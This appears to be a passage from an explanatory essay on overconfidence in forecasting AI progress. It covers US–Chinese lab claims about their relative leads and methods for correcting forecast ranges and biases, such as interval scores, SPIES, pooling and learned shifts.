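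That description was fair in May. Open models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind on average this year. Anthropic also had private information, since it had given its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. An insider who knows about unreleased models can be right to claim a bigger lead than outsiders can measure.

Still, the paper isn't a neutral report of what Anthropic's staff believe. The company wants stricter export controls, so it has a reason to describe a lead that is large enough to be worth protecting but small enough to lose.

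Anthropic's explanation of the gap is easier to dispute than the gap's size. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and large-scale copying of American models' outputs. If so, the US lead in underlying ability is larger than its lead in models. Anthropic may be overrating American labs by explaining away their rivals' success, but its explanation could also be correct.

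佘 (2026) disputes Anthropic's explanation in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, noting that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on its predecessor even after American labs had strengthened their defences against copying. That counts a little against the explanation, but Moonshot could have trained the model partly on material from before the defences were strengthened, and one model isn't enough to settle the question.

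### What Chinese labs have claimed

Moonshot has slightly overrated its own models on one occasion and been about right on another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports that Moonshot called Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, comparable to the best American models, and contrasts this claim with a joint assessment by the US and British governments.

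That assessment was much less favorable, with overall scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking, so it can't refute a claim about general ability.

Moonshot's published test results are a better check on its claim. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and GPT-5.6-Sol on 19. An independent index ranked it third, behind those two models. So Moonshot's own results placed K3 accurately, and "comparable to the best" was a generous summary of them. Raschka puts K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out.

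In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its own benchmarks put roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55, Opus 5.5 at 58 and Astra at 53, so this time Moonshot was right about its position.

Other people in Chinese AI have been more pessimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap might be widening. Anthropic's paper also reports that executives at top Chinese labs worry about falling further behind because they lack chips.

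We can't grade Lin's forecast until at least 2029. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the same conference that a Chinese company was quite likely to lead the world within the same period. It would be hard to defend both forecasts on the same evidence, so the disagreement suggests that one or both men were too sure.

Tang's worry looks too pessimistic so far. The lag behind the frontier at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Three models aren't much of a trend, and the figures measure how far open models trail closed ones, but all three models are Chinese.

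Many Chinese commentators were pessimistic again in the autumn. 佘 writes that American labs released one leading model after another in September and October while Chinese labs released nothing that attracted much attention, and people asked whether Chinese models were finished. He admits he feared his earlier praise would look foolish. Artificial Analysis then ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, and estimated that the model would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three.

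This looks like underplacement, although the doubters were right about the gap on the day before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in late July, and unless another open model had passed it, the lag would have grown to about six months by that day. The doubters' mistake was to treat a pause between releases as a lasting decline.

### Labs that thought they were losing

In two well-known documents from the American AI industry, people underrated their own side. In December 2018, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left its board that year, emailed its leaders. He wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, he put their chances of being relevant compared with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind at "0%. Not 1%." He thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately.

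Four years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google was trying to catch up. Musk had underrated OpenAI, but his forecast applied only if the company didn't change dramatically, and it did. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. We don't know what would have happened without the money, so OpenAI's success is weaker evidence than it seems that Musk was too pessimistic. His certainty is easier to criticise, because a forecast of 0% left no room for having misjudged a young company in a quickly changing field.

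The other document is a memo, leaked in May 2023, in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. The engineer accepted that Google's models were still slightly better than open ones, but thought volunteers were improving open models so fast that neither company was in a position to win.

The memo was wrong about who would be ahead. Three and a half years later, the best closed models still lead the best open ones. Google itself recovered. In Epoch AI's data, its Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 scored 154.0, two points more than the GPT-5.2 that OpenAI released a few weeks later. But the engineer was right that closed labs would find it hard to build a long lead, since their advantage is only about four months.

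Neither document shows what most people at OpenAI or Google believed. Musk was no longer on OpenAI's board, and the memo was one engineer's opinion. We also know about both because they were striking. If the engineer had written that Google was in second place and would probably stay near the front, the memo might never have leaked.

Labs' own benchmark scores are less affected by selection. A study by the research programme SPAR (2026) compared 194 scores that labs had reported for their own models with independent results. The labs' figures were five percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs.

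If every lab's scores are five points too high, the labs are still ranked correctly. A lab gains an unfair advantage only if it compares its own score for its model with an independent score for a rival's. A high score may also only mean that the lab chose settings that suited its model, so it isn't good evidence of what the staff believed. The same project found that the measured gap between the US and China varied almost fivefold depending on the metric, so someone could exaggerate a country's position by choosing a favorable metric, without misreporting any figures.

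### Does fast progress make labs overrate themselves?

AI has beaten most forecasts since 2022. If Moore and Healy's model applies here, labs and countries would have tended to overrate their lead in those years, at least where they couldn't see their rivals' work.

Schmidt's estimate fits the model. He made it when American progress was rapid and few people in the US were paying close attention to Chinese labs, and American estimates shrank as those labs published more. Musk's email also fits, because building advanced AI looked extremely hard in 2018, and the model predicts that people underrate themselves on hard tasks.

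The Google memo and the Chinese pessimists don't fit the model. AI was improving very fast in 2023 and 2026, yet these people thought they were falling behind. The model could still explain their views if they knew more about their rivals' successes than about their own side's. American labs publicize their best results, and so did the volunteers who worried the Google engineer. But we aren't testing the model if we wait to see which error occurred and then attribute overplacement to hidden rivals and underplacement to visible ones.

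The evidence is also very thin, with little more than a dozen claims, many of which became well known because they were bold, gloomy or leaked. Several are about the same gap between the same two countries, and most come from people with something to gain. Chinese executives who want more chips have a reason to sound worried, and an American company that wants export controls has a reason to call its lead fragile. I wouldn't expect this sample to give a reliable estimate even of how often labs overrate themselves.

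### A survey that could settle it

A better test would ask staff at, say, ten competing labs in both countries, all on the same day, how many months their lab's best model, released or not, was ahead of or behind each rival's. They would give a central estimate and an 80% interval. They would also answer anonymously and earn money for accuracy, so that they had less reason to say what suited their employer.

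The answers would reveal some overplacement before anyone measured anything. Suppose lab A's staff say they are *a* months ahead of lab B, B's staff say they are *b* months ahead of A, and A's real lead is L months. Then:

total overplacement = (a − L) + (b + L) = a + b

The real lead cancels out when the two labs' estimates of their own leads are added together. If A's staff say they are five months ahead and B's staff say they are two months behind, *b* is −2 and the total is 3, so the two labs together overrate themselves by three months. If the total is negative, they together underrate themselves.

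To find out which lab is wrong, an independent evaluator would have to run the same private tests on both labs' best models that week. This is the hardest part to arrange. Labs sometimes give outsiders access to internal data, as Anthropic did with METR, but getting it from labs in two rival countries would be much harder. Without access to unreleased models, the survey could ask only about public ones.

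Each lab's staff should also estimate the gap between two other labs. If lab A's staff overstate lab B's lead over lab C as much as their own lead over B, they misjudge gaps in general rather than favoring their own lab. The world history study did not include this comparison.

Finally, the survey should ask separately about mathematics, hacking, robotics and other kinds of work, and about how much progress staff had expected in each. AI will have beaten expectations in some and fallen short in others during the same year, which would allow a fair test of Moore and Healy's model.

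## Which correction fits which error

A forecaster whose ranges are too narrow should widen them, and one who keeps expecting too little progress should raise her forecasts. Someone who overrates her own lab needs to think harder about its rivals. General advice to be more modest can do harm, because one person can make several errors in different directions. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* gives the example of a student who is sure that she scored below 60% and came last, when she got 75% right and came near the middle of the class. She was overprecise, but she also underestimated her score and underplaced herself, and telling her to think less of her abilities would make those last two errors worse.

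### Scoring a widened or shifted forecast

We can compare corrections with the *interval score*, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends for forecasts given as ranges. Lower scores are better:

interval score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance of any miss

Here α is the chance the forecaster gives to the outcome falling outside her interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses the interval adds a penalty of 10.

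The factor of 2/α means that a forecaster expects the best score when she reports what she believes. Suppose she raises the top of her 80% interval by one point. The extra width adds one point to her penalty, but the change removes 10 points if the outcome is above the interval. It is worth doing as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than 10%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so she expects the best score when she leaves exactly 10% above her interval and 10% below it.

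Suppose a forecaster predicts AI's score on a mathematics test. Her median is 32%, her 80% interval runs from 20% to 50%, and AI scores 94%. The median and the outcome match Todd's account of his FrontierMath forecast, but the interval is invented. The interval is 30 points wide and misses the outcome by 44 points, so it scores 30 + 440 = 470.

She could have widened the interval or moved it up. To do either without going below 0% or above 100%, we can use *log-odds*. The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has about 2 and 98% has about 4, so equal steps in log-odds cover fewer percentage points near the ends of the scale.

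| Illustrative forecast | 80% interval | Score if AI reaches 94% | Score if AI stalls at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% to 50% | 470 | 30 |
| Twice as wide in log-odds | 11.7% to 68% | 316 | 56 |
| Shifted up by 2 log-odds units | 64.9% to 88.1% | 82 | 372 |

When AI reaches 94%, doubling the interval removes a third of the penalty, while the shift removes more than four fifths. But if progress had stalled at 30%, the shift would have turned a good forecast into a very bad one, while the wider interval's penalty would have been only 26 points higher than the original's.

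Widening is therefore a fairly low-risk precaution, while shifting relies on guessing the direction of the error. If 94% and 30% were the only possible outcomes, widening would beat the original forecast whenever 94% had more than about a 15% chance. The shift would beat widening only if that chance were above about 57%.

Interval scores are in the units of the question, so a miss on a revenue forecast in dollars would far outweigh a miss on a benchmark. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) scores AI forecasting systems with a weighted interval score and avoids this problem by ranking the systems against each other within each question.

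### Ranges that are wide enough

One way to widen a range is to base it on the spread of past errors. In *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, forecasters compared their past predictions with the infection rates that followed, separately for each number of days ahead, and set their 68% and 95% ranges from those errors. The method can work well when there are many errors to learn from. In *Forecasting crude oil futures price with energy uncertainty*, 95% ranges built in a similar way contained 94% to 95% of oil prices a month ahead, and 92% to 93% three months ahead.

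AI forecasters have much shorter records, but even ten errors are useful. Ben, the invented forecaster who kept expecting too little progress, had ten standardised errors, ranging from −0.6 to +2.7. If his next error comes from the same distribution, it has a 9 in 11 (82%) chance of falling between those two values, so his next 80% range should run from about 0.6 of his stated standard deviations below his central forecast to 2.7 above it.

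If Ben ignored the direction of his errors and kept his range symmetrical, he would need to extend it 2.2 standard deviations each way for the same coverage. That range is a third wider, and its centre is still too low.

Forecasters without a track record can change how they state their ranges. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) tested a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. A person sees every possible outcome divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. A computer then works out the 90% range, so the person doesn't have to name its two ends. For a benchmark, the bins might be 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, so a forecaster who expects a score of about 30% must at least consider 90–100%.

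| What people estimated | Participants | Direct 90% ranges that held | SPIES 90% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington a month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

SPIES reduced overprecision in all three experiments, but removed it completely only in the first. In the experiment on presidents, it doubled the average width of the ranges from 18 years to 36. The midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the truth in any experiment, so we shouldn't expect SPIES to correct a bias about the pace of AI.

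Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wider ranges were partly an artefact. Someone who sees nine bins may feel that she should put something in each, even if she thinks some outcomes are impossible. They therefore asked people for a best guess, had some of them fill in bins, and measured everyone's confidence in the guess the same way.

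Across ten studies, filling in the bins usually made people more confident. In two studies on basketball games, it raised their estimated chance of being within five points of the right answer by about five percentage points. People tended to put most of their probability close to their first guess, which seems to have convinced them that the guess was right.

Hu and Simmons also found signs of the artefact. Some participants first marked the outcomes they considered possible, and more than 60% of them then gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't marked. Haran and colleagues had reported that people who used SPIES later gave wider ranges even without the bins, but Hu and Simmons couldn't replicate this.

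The two sets of results are compatible, because a person can give a wider range and still end up more confident in her best guess. The reason people put probability in the outer bins may not matter to a tournament organiser who wants ranges that contain the outcome, but it matters a great deal to an executive who fills in the bins and then decides based on how confident she feels. Hu and Simmons tested only members of the public, so experts could respond differently.

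Bin size also affects how wide people's ranges are. Haran and colleagues found that people spread their probability over more bins when the bins were smaller, but not over enough of them to keep their ranges as wide. Asking when AGI will arrive with one bin per year may therefore produce narrower ranges than asking with one bin per decade.

Feedback has a mixed record too. Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004), in *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, asked people to forecast ranges for series of numbers and then gave them feedback on those ranges. The ranges were too narrow at first but improved significantly, mainly because people learned how noisy the series were. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, gave people feedback on their confidence about which of two cities was larger and found no improvement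 in experiments with 610 and 871 participants.

A third trial shows that training against overconfidence can worsen underconfidence. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts' 90% ranges had been too narrow, and the course improved them. But the analysts had been underconfident on true-or-false questions, and afterwards they were more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts generally less confident but no better at judging what they knew.

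Feedback on AI forecasts should therefore include the direction of each miss. If Ben hears only that half of his 80% ranges missed the outcome, he will probably widen them. If he also hears that those ranges were all too low, he has a reason to raise his forecasts.

### Keeping disagreement in a group forecast

A group can also make its forecast too narrow when it combines its members' answers. Suppose one person expects AI to score 30% on a test, with an 80% range from 20% to 40%, and another expects 70%, with a range from 60% to 80%. If we average the ends of their ranges, the group's range is 40% to 60%, which contains neither person's central forecast. Statisticians call this averaging *quantiles*. The group can instead *pool* the distributions by averaging the probabilities they give to each possible score. If both distributions are bell curves, the pooled 80% range runs from about 23%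 to 77%.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) explains when each method fits. If the forecasters are describing different futures that could both happen, their disagreement reflects real uncertainty, and a pool keeps it. If each forecaster is giving a noisy version of the same distribution, the disagreement is mostly error, and averaging quantiles removes it.

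People who disagree about AI are often describing different futures, such as one in which AI soon automates AI research and one in which it doesn't. In the LEAP panel, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance in the combined forecasts. Averaging the experts' quantiles would remove that variance and, if the distribution kept the same shape, narrow the group's range by at least about 30%.

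The choice of method makes a large difference in practice. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods on 49 studies in which experts had also answered questions with known answers. A standard statistical test rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted pools in two.

Pooling can also make a forecast too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if every forecaster's stated uncertainty is realistic, the pool is underconfident whenever they disagree. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that averaged quantiles, though always narrower than averaged probabilities, can give the better forecast. So pooling is the right choice mainly when forecasters are each too certain and disagree with one another.

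Combining forecasts does little when the forecasters are all wrong in the same way. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a combined forecast can remain overconfident if the individual forecasts are overconfident and too alike. If every forecaster expects AI to score 25% to 35% and it scores 94%, no method of combining their forecasts will help much.

### Moving a forecast that is too slow or too fast

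To correct an error of pace, a forecaster has to move the centre of her forecast. She can do this by continuing the recent trend, a rule that individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat. For benchmark scores, log-odds are a better scale than percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 in log-odds, and the same step takes a score from 10% to 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%.

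A single benchmark's history can be misleading, as the S-curve that predicted 77% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 showed. The curve started from a score of about 1%, where one or two more correct answers change the log-odds a lot. A forecaster can guard against this by also using a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. The four percentage benchmarks in AI Digest's survey for 2025 form a small reference class.

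| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 80.9% | 26 | 1.2 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 47 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40.7% | 39 | 3.5 |

Adding the median gain of 2.1 in log-odds to FrontierMath's score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 would have given a forecast of 85% for the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September. Adding the median gain in percentage points would have given 84%, so the choice of scale hardly matters for scores near the middle, but it does matter near the ends. From a starting score of 80%, adding percentage points gives an impossible 123%, while adding log-odds gives 97%.

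Four benchmarks from one year are a small reference class, and AI Digest chose tests that AI hadn't yet mastered. The harder problem is deciding which cases are similar. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in the 25 years from 2000, which suggests about a 4% chance each year that someone will solve another. AI's record on hard mathematics tests suggests a much higher chance. Both reference classes are reasonable, but a forecaster who used only the first would have been badly surprised in September 2026.

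A forecaster with a record can instead learn a shift from her own signed errors. She shouldn't apply the whole average error, because part of it is luck. A standard way to shrink it towards zero is:

shift = n/(n + k) × average signed error

Here n is the number of independent past forecasts, and k is the variance of the individual errors divided by the variance of the biases we expect among forecasters. Larger random errors make k larger and the shift smaller.

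Ben's average standardised error was +1.2 over ten forecasts. If k is 2 and the outcomes were independent, he should raise each forecast by 1.0 times its stated standard deviation. If the outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, his ten forecasts provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and he should raise each forecast by about 0.6 times its stated standard deviation.

The size of the shift should also depend on how far ahead the forecast is. LEAP's median expert forecast 31% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the outcome was 40.7%, an error of +0.42 in log-odds. Adding 0.42 to the panel's forecast for 2027 would raise it only from 55% to 65%. But the 2027 deadline was more than four times as far away when the experts answered. If the error grows in proportion to time, the shift should be at least 1.7, which would raise the forecast to 87%. That is much closer to the 94%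 AI had already reached, although one error is far too little evidence to set a shift confidently.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows a learned shift in use outside AI. Bright Line Watch surveys experts about American democracy and publishes their median forecasts for six events alongside versions adjusted for the experts' pessimism. Publishing both is good practice because readers can later check whether the adjustment helped.

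The best-known correction for pace is to add delay. It comes from research on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to think they will finish their own work sooner than they do. Students in Buehler and colleagues' experiment estimated 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, so the right multiplier was about 1.24. Company leaders' predictions have needed a bigger one. Todd's rule is to read "six months" as six to 18 months, which means multiplying by between one and three.

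The same correction makes a forecast worse if the predicted date is already too late. It would have lengthened the observers' estimate from 8.5 days to 10.5 and increased their error from 1.7 days to 3.7. In December 2024, AI researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem in 30 years. Lengthening that forecast by the same proportion would have made it 37 years and increased their error from about 28 years to 35.

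"Everything takes longer than you expect" is therefore useful advice for someone forecasting her own project only if her record shows that she usually finishes late. It is poor advice for an outsider forecasting a field that has kept beating expectations.

### Judging rivals by the same standard

A lab that corrects its forecasts of its own progress can end up overrating its position relative to rivals. Suppose a lab expects both itself and a rival to reach a milestone in June 2028. It then notices that its systems have usually reached milestones a year earlier than it forecast, and moves its own date to June 2027. Unless it also reconsiders the rival's date, it will believe that it is a year ahead of the rival. In Moore and Healy's model, students make the same mistake when they learn that they did well on an easy quiz.

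The first remedy is to ask the same question about rivals. A lab that asks its staff when their next model will be ready should also ask when each rival's will be, and why. If staff expect their own lab to solve a training data problem in three months, they should explain why the rival would need longer.

Many of the entrepreneurs in Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's survey gave their own business better odds than similar businesses even when asked about both, so asking isn't enough by itself. But the two answers show how big an advantage they are claiming, and someone else can then ask them to justify it.

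Averaging forecasts from staff at several labs can also correct for their bias towards their own lab. Suppose staff at three labs each give their own lab a 60% chance of releasing the best model next year and each rival 20%. The chances they give their own labs add up to 180%, which is impossible. Averaging all three sets of forecasts gives each lab 33%, because the biases cancel out. This works only if the labs favour themselves about equally. If a leading lab's rivals exaggerated more than it did, the average would understate its lead.

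Giving both models the same independent tests helps with the part of the ranking that anyone can measure. The same evaluator should run the tests with the same settings, because labs tend to report higher scores for their own models than independent evaluators do.

The last remedy is to reward employees for accurately forecasting how their company will rank. AI companies usually reward confidence that they will win, at least informally, since few people get promoted for saying that a rival's model will be better. A company could instead pay a bonus that shrinks with the square of the difference between each stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the company has a 30% chance of coming first, an employee who says 60% can expect to lose 9% more of the full bonus (0.3²) than one who says 30%.

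Rewards for accuracy also have limits. Moore and Healy paid students for accurate predictions, and the students still overplaced themselves on easy quizzes. Money gives people a reason to be honest and to look for information, but it doesn't give them access to what a rival is keeping secret.

### When progress changes speed

The main objection to a learned shift is that it assumes forecasters will keep making the same error. Most of the evidence that they expect too little progress comes from 2022 to 2026. If a shortage of chips or a government decision slowed AI down in 2027, forecasters who had just learned to raise their forecasts would be raising them as progress slowed. In the table of illustrative forecasts, the shifted interval scores 372 when progress stalls, far worse than the original interval's 30.

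Progress has already changed speed several times. On FrontierMath, the best score rose by about 0.31 log-odds units a month from June 2024 to April 2025, by 0.13 a month for the rest of 2025, and by about 0.37 a month from then until September 2026. A shift learned from either of the first two periods would have been wrong for the next.

Forecasters can let the correction change over time, which is the subject of *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). Giving recent errors more weight lets a correction adapt sooner, but the correction then relies on fewer errors. No correction based on past errors can respond to a change until the change appears in the record.

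It is better to mix the scenarios. Suppose the forecaster in the illustration gives a 50% chance each to her original forecast, in which progress is slow, and the shifted one. If both forecasts are roughly bell curves in log-odds, her combined 80% interval runs from 23.7% to 85.1%.

| Illustrative forecast | 80% interval | Score if AI reaches 94% | Score if AI stalls at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the two | 40.5% to 73.1% | 242 | 137 |
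| Equal mixture of the two | 23.7% to 85.1% | 151 | 61 |

The mixture is never the best forecast, but it avoids both severe failures. It also does better on both outcomes than a forecast halfway between the two, the kind Todd often made. The halfway forecast would do best if AI scored about 56%. But if the question is whether a faster trend will continue or end, a result in the middle may be the least likely. Forecasting the midpoint is then the same mistake as averaging two people's quantiles when they are describing different futures.

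Mixing scenarios still requires judgment, because someone has to choose the scenarios and their weights. A forecaster who has been surprised by fast progress should include a scenario faster than the recent trend, not only a slowdown, especially now that AI does part of the research. She can revise the weights as results come in. If a score halfway through the year is three times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, equal weights should become 75% for the fast scenario and 25% for the slow one.

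### What AI forecasters add

AI systems can now do much of this work. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. On Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

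Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes part of this. It argues that many ForecastBench questions can be answered from sports or climate records, and that nobody has checked whether the top systems are forecasting independently or mostly repeating market prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the concern about copying is especially relevant to AI progress because a system that repeats a market's price will also repeat the market's bias.

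On questions about AI, the systems do seem to share people's bias. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in September. Their estimate is close to the 4% a year that the history of human attempts suggests, though they may have reached it another way. Adding 2 log-odds units would have raised their estimate to 28%.

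One 5% event is weak evidence, and Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. But if the AI forecasters make the same errors as people, adding their forecasts to those of a human group would make the group look larger without correcting its bias.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is their low cost. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can give a full probability distribution for hundreds of AI benchmarks every month under the same assumptions. These forecasts would provide the track records that human forecasters of AI mostly lack. Researchers could also ask systems built by rival labs which lab will have the best model next year, and see whether each one favours its maker.

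AI systems could also help with mixing scenarios, by forecasting what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing or if AI doubled the speed of research. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but think the systems are still behind the best people. To study the problem, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

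A shift is even harder to learn for an AI forecaster, because its developers may replace it within months, before many of its forecasts about AI have come due. The old system's errors may not be a good guide to the new one's. Researchers also can't estimate the new system's shift by asking it about past years, because it may have learned the outcomes in training.
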